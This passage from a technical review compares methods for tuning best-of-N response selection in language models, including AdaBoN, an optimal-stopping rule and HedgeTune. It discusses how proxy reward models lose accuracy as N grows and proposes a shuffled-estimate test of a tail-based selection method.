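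If a group contains many misplaced prompts, its estimates vary more, so τ comes out larger and the pull towards the average weakens. A single misplaced prompt hardly affects the group's spread, so it barely weakens the pull on its own estimate. The warning is usually needed to detect such isolated prompts.

To save time, Hsu and colleagues suggest training a small model to predict κ directly from a numerical representation of the prompt. This prediction could replace the group average in the formula, so nobody would have to define groups. It would have the same weakness if the unusual prompts were worded like ordinary ones.

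### Dividing a budget after a first batch

Two other methods use an initial batch of scores to decide how many responses to generate, rather than how cautiously to select among them. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides one sampling budget among several prompts. In a simple case with two prompts, each response succeeds with probability 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.05 on the hard one. Generating 25 responses to each prompt solves 1.72 prompts on average. Generating ten for each and then using the other 30 on whichever prompt is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

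For real-valued rewards, AdaBoN works in three steps:

1. It generates a first batch of responses to every prompt and scores them.
2. It fits a smooth curve to each prompt's scores and simulates how much further draws would raise the best score.
3. It assigns the remaining responses one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

AdaBoN's fitted curve is a kernel density estimate, which places a small normal distribution around every observed score. The curve's tail beyond the highest score is therefore always normal, so AdaBoN assumes the tail shape (ξ = 0) that Best-of-Tails tries to estimate.

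In the main experiments, each group of five prompts shared 600 responses, an average of 120 per prompt. The first batch used 90 per prompt, leaving 150 to divide among them. Raman and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model on 50 groups of prompts from the AlpacaEval collection. They added up the best score for each prompt in a group and counted a win when AdaBoN's total was higher than that of an even split, and a tie as half a win. The median win rate was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the pairing. With 20 prompts per group, it was between 0.57 and 0.74.

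These gains are modest partly because the two methods share the first 90 responses, and the best of 120 responses is among the last 30 only a quarter of the time. The gain was smallest on AlpacaEval for a pairing whose scores were mostly skewed to the left, with a short upper tail, so more sampling could raise the best score only slightly.

A simpler rule, which divided the remaining responses in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, did no better than an even split. Fitting a normal distribution and simulating from it worked almost as well as the kernel estimate for many pairings. The useful quantity seems to be the expected improvement over the best score so far, which depends on both that score and the spread.

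Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN is competitive with even splits that have 20% more responses. This claim rests on a weaker measure, the "expected survival time", which adds up AdaBoN's chances of at least tying with even splits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 240 responses per prompt. Its median was between 148 and 153. By definition, both methods draw on the same sequence of rewards, and ties count in full. But a larger budget often finds no better response for any of the five prompts, so an even split of 120 responses per prompt would also score about 148 against other even splits.

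### Stopping when the next response is not worth its cost

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each prompt separately. They start from a classic puzzle called Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes containing random prizes and may keep only the best one. If all the boxes have the same known prize distribution, the optimal rule is to stop once the best prize reaches a level z at which

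average of max(0, prize − z) = cost of a box.

For exponentially distributed prizes with mean μ and cost c per box, this gives z = μ·ln(μ/c). A prize exceeds z with probability c/μ, so if each box costs 2% of the average prize, the search takes 50 boxes on average.

The reward distribution for a new prompt is unknown, so the algorithm estimates its upper half after a minimum number of responses and updates the estimate after each new one. It raises e to the power of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the results above the median. This assumes that the scores have a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. With 50 responses, the fit estimates a single scale from 25 values. If the assumption is right, the chance error is about 20%, compared with 38% for a Hill estimate from seven values.

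The algorithm then adds a safety margin to the scale so that it doesn't stop too early. The margin is

√(ln n · ln(1/δ)/n)

after n responses, where δ sets the level of confidence. For δ = 0.1 it is 42% at n = 50 and 13% at n = 960.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts, with four language models and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. To make rewards comparable between prompts, they measured how close the best response's reward came to the prompt's estimated 99th percentile. For demanding targets, the method reached the same level as best-of-N selection with a fixed N, using 15–35% fewer responses.

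With equal average budgets, it won about 54% of comparisons when the budget exceeded 100 responses, but only about half with the smallest budgets, which is no better than chance. A user with a few dozen responses would therefore gain little.

Both methods show that an initial batch of samples helps predict the proxy rewards of later samples, but neither study measured true quality. If a reward model makes large errors on one prompt, those errors can widen the upper tail of that prompt's rewards, and AdaBoN would then give the prompt more of the budget.

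### Tuning the strength of selection with labels

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues designed to find the best N, uses no tail index. It replaces each proxy reward with its percentile u and uses labels to measure the average true quality Q(u) at each percentile. Differentiating the average quality of the winner with respect to N gives the condition for the best N:

∫ Q(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

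The factor 1 + N·ln u is positive only when u > e^(−1/N), which at N = 32 means the top 3% of scores. Raising N shifts selection from responses below that point to responses above it, and the condition holds when this shift no longer changes average quality. A similar condition gives the best temperature for soft best-of-N selection. Because HedgeTune uses percentiles, the user doesn't need to choose a zero point or a maximum for the rewards.

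Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as N changes. This is true if Q(u) changes direction at most once, but not for every Q(u). Suppose that half of the responses in the bottom 80% of scores are correct, along with all of those between the 80th and 95th percentiles, none between the 95th and 99.9th, and all in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 55% at N = 1, 61% at N = 5, 10% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 5,000. An algorithm that solves the condition could return the trough instead of the peak, so it is safer to calculate the whole curve.

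In their main test, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses to each of 800 AlpacaFarm prompts and treated scores from the reward model AlpacaRM as true quality. They trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where reward hacking occurred, soft best-of-N selection with a tuned temperature reached the peak in true quality and stayed there as N grew. The best setting was equivalent to choosing a response at random when the proxy always disagreed with true quality.

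HedgeTune requires a label for every response it uses. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one labelled response per prompt, plus unlabelled responses to rank it against. It weights a labelled response at percentile u by N·u^(N−1), in proportion to how often best-of-N selection would return that response.

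This plain weighted average uses labels inefficiently. With one label for each of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, it is about as precise as an average over 81 labelled winners at N = 32, or 41 at N = 64. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a model that predicts the missing labels. They then choose the N whose improvement over a single response has the highest lower confidence bound. If no bound is above zero, they generate only one response.

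Like the labelled audit by Gui and colleagues, these methods choose one setting for a whole task. They are the baseline that a tail estimate has to beat by adding information about individual prompts. Sriraman and Block strengthen the case for this baseline by proving that best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is statistically optimal under mild conditions when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, and that earlier alternatives are not. They also propose a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking in this setting.

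### A test with shuffled estimates

A direct test of the warning would start with large pools of labelled responses. The researcher could split a pool of 4,096 responses to one prompt into 128 separate batches of 32, or into 64 separate batches of 64. They would then compute κ for every batch and make three sets of comparisons.

When each prompt has two batches, the correlation between their ln κ values across prompts estimates the real share in the first table without assuming a power law. A more intuitive measure is how often the two batches agree on whether α is above or below 1.5. If ln κ is roughly normal and τ is 0.3, they should agree 59% of the time at N = 32 and 63% at N = 64, compared with 50% by chance. If τ is 0.5, they should agree 68% of the time at N = 32 and 73% at N = 64.

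**Coverage.** The 95% interval from each batch should contain the prompt's true κ 95% of the time. Two estimates are reasonable stand-ins for the true value. The first is the average κ over the 128 small batches, which has a chance error of only about 4%. Checking how often the intervals contain this average tests whether they are wide enough to account for chance error. The second is an estimate from the top 64 values of the whole pool, which describes a more distant part of the tail. If the intervals contain the first value often enough but not the second, the problem is bias.

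**Selection.** The researcher would apply several rules to the same batches and compare the true quality of the selected responses:

| Rule | What a comparison with Best-of-Tails would show |
|---|---|
| The best single α for all prompts | Whether adapting to the prompt helps at all |
| κ shuffled between prompts | Whether κ contains useful information about its own prompt |
| κ from another batch of the same prompt | Whether the benefit comes from the prompt or from chance features of the batch, such as one outlier |
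| Standard deviation of all N scores in place of κ | Whether the tail adds anything to the overall spread |
| Best-of-N selection with a tuned N | Whether the method beats the simplest use of labels |

Shuffling the estimates across prompts is the most informative comparison because it leaves the overall mix of α values unchanged. Best-of-Tails is then cautious just as often, but on the wrong prompts.

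The researcher should choose the constants on half of the prompts and measure quality on the other half. Adding up each response's selection probability times its true quality, instead of drawing one response, avoids unnecessary noise. If the effect of shuffling varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average effect over 1,319 problems would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

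Researchers have completed parts of this test:

| Part | Work so far |
|---|---|
| Large labelled pools | Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per prompt; Yano and colleagues generated 10,000 per problem and language model; the AlpacaFarm data contain 12,600 for each of 1,000 prompts |
| Repeated small batches | Hsu and colleagues drew ten per prompt at each N, including 32 and 64, but reported only average quality |
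| Agreement and coverage for κ | Not reported |
| Comparison with fixed rules | Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with both extremes of α, but not with the best α in between |
| Comparison with shuffled κ | Not reported |

The agreement and coverage tests need no new responses, and the AlpacaFarm pools alone would supply 393 batches of 32 for each prompt. The selection test is harder to arrange. The MBPP+ programming data of Gui and colleagues include reward models that do harm at these sample sizes, but they contain only 32 responses per prompt, enough for one batch. Larger pools would need more computation but no human labelling, since running the tests shows whether a program passes.
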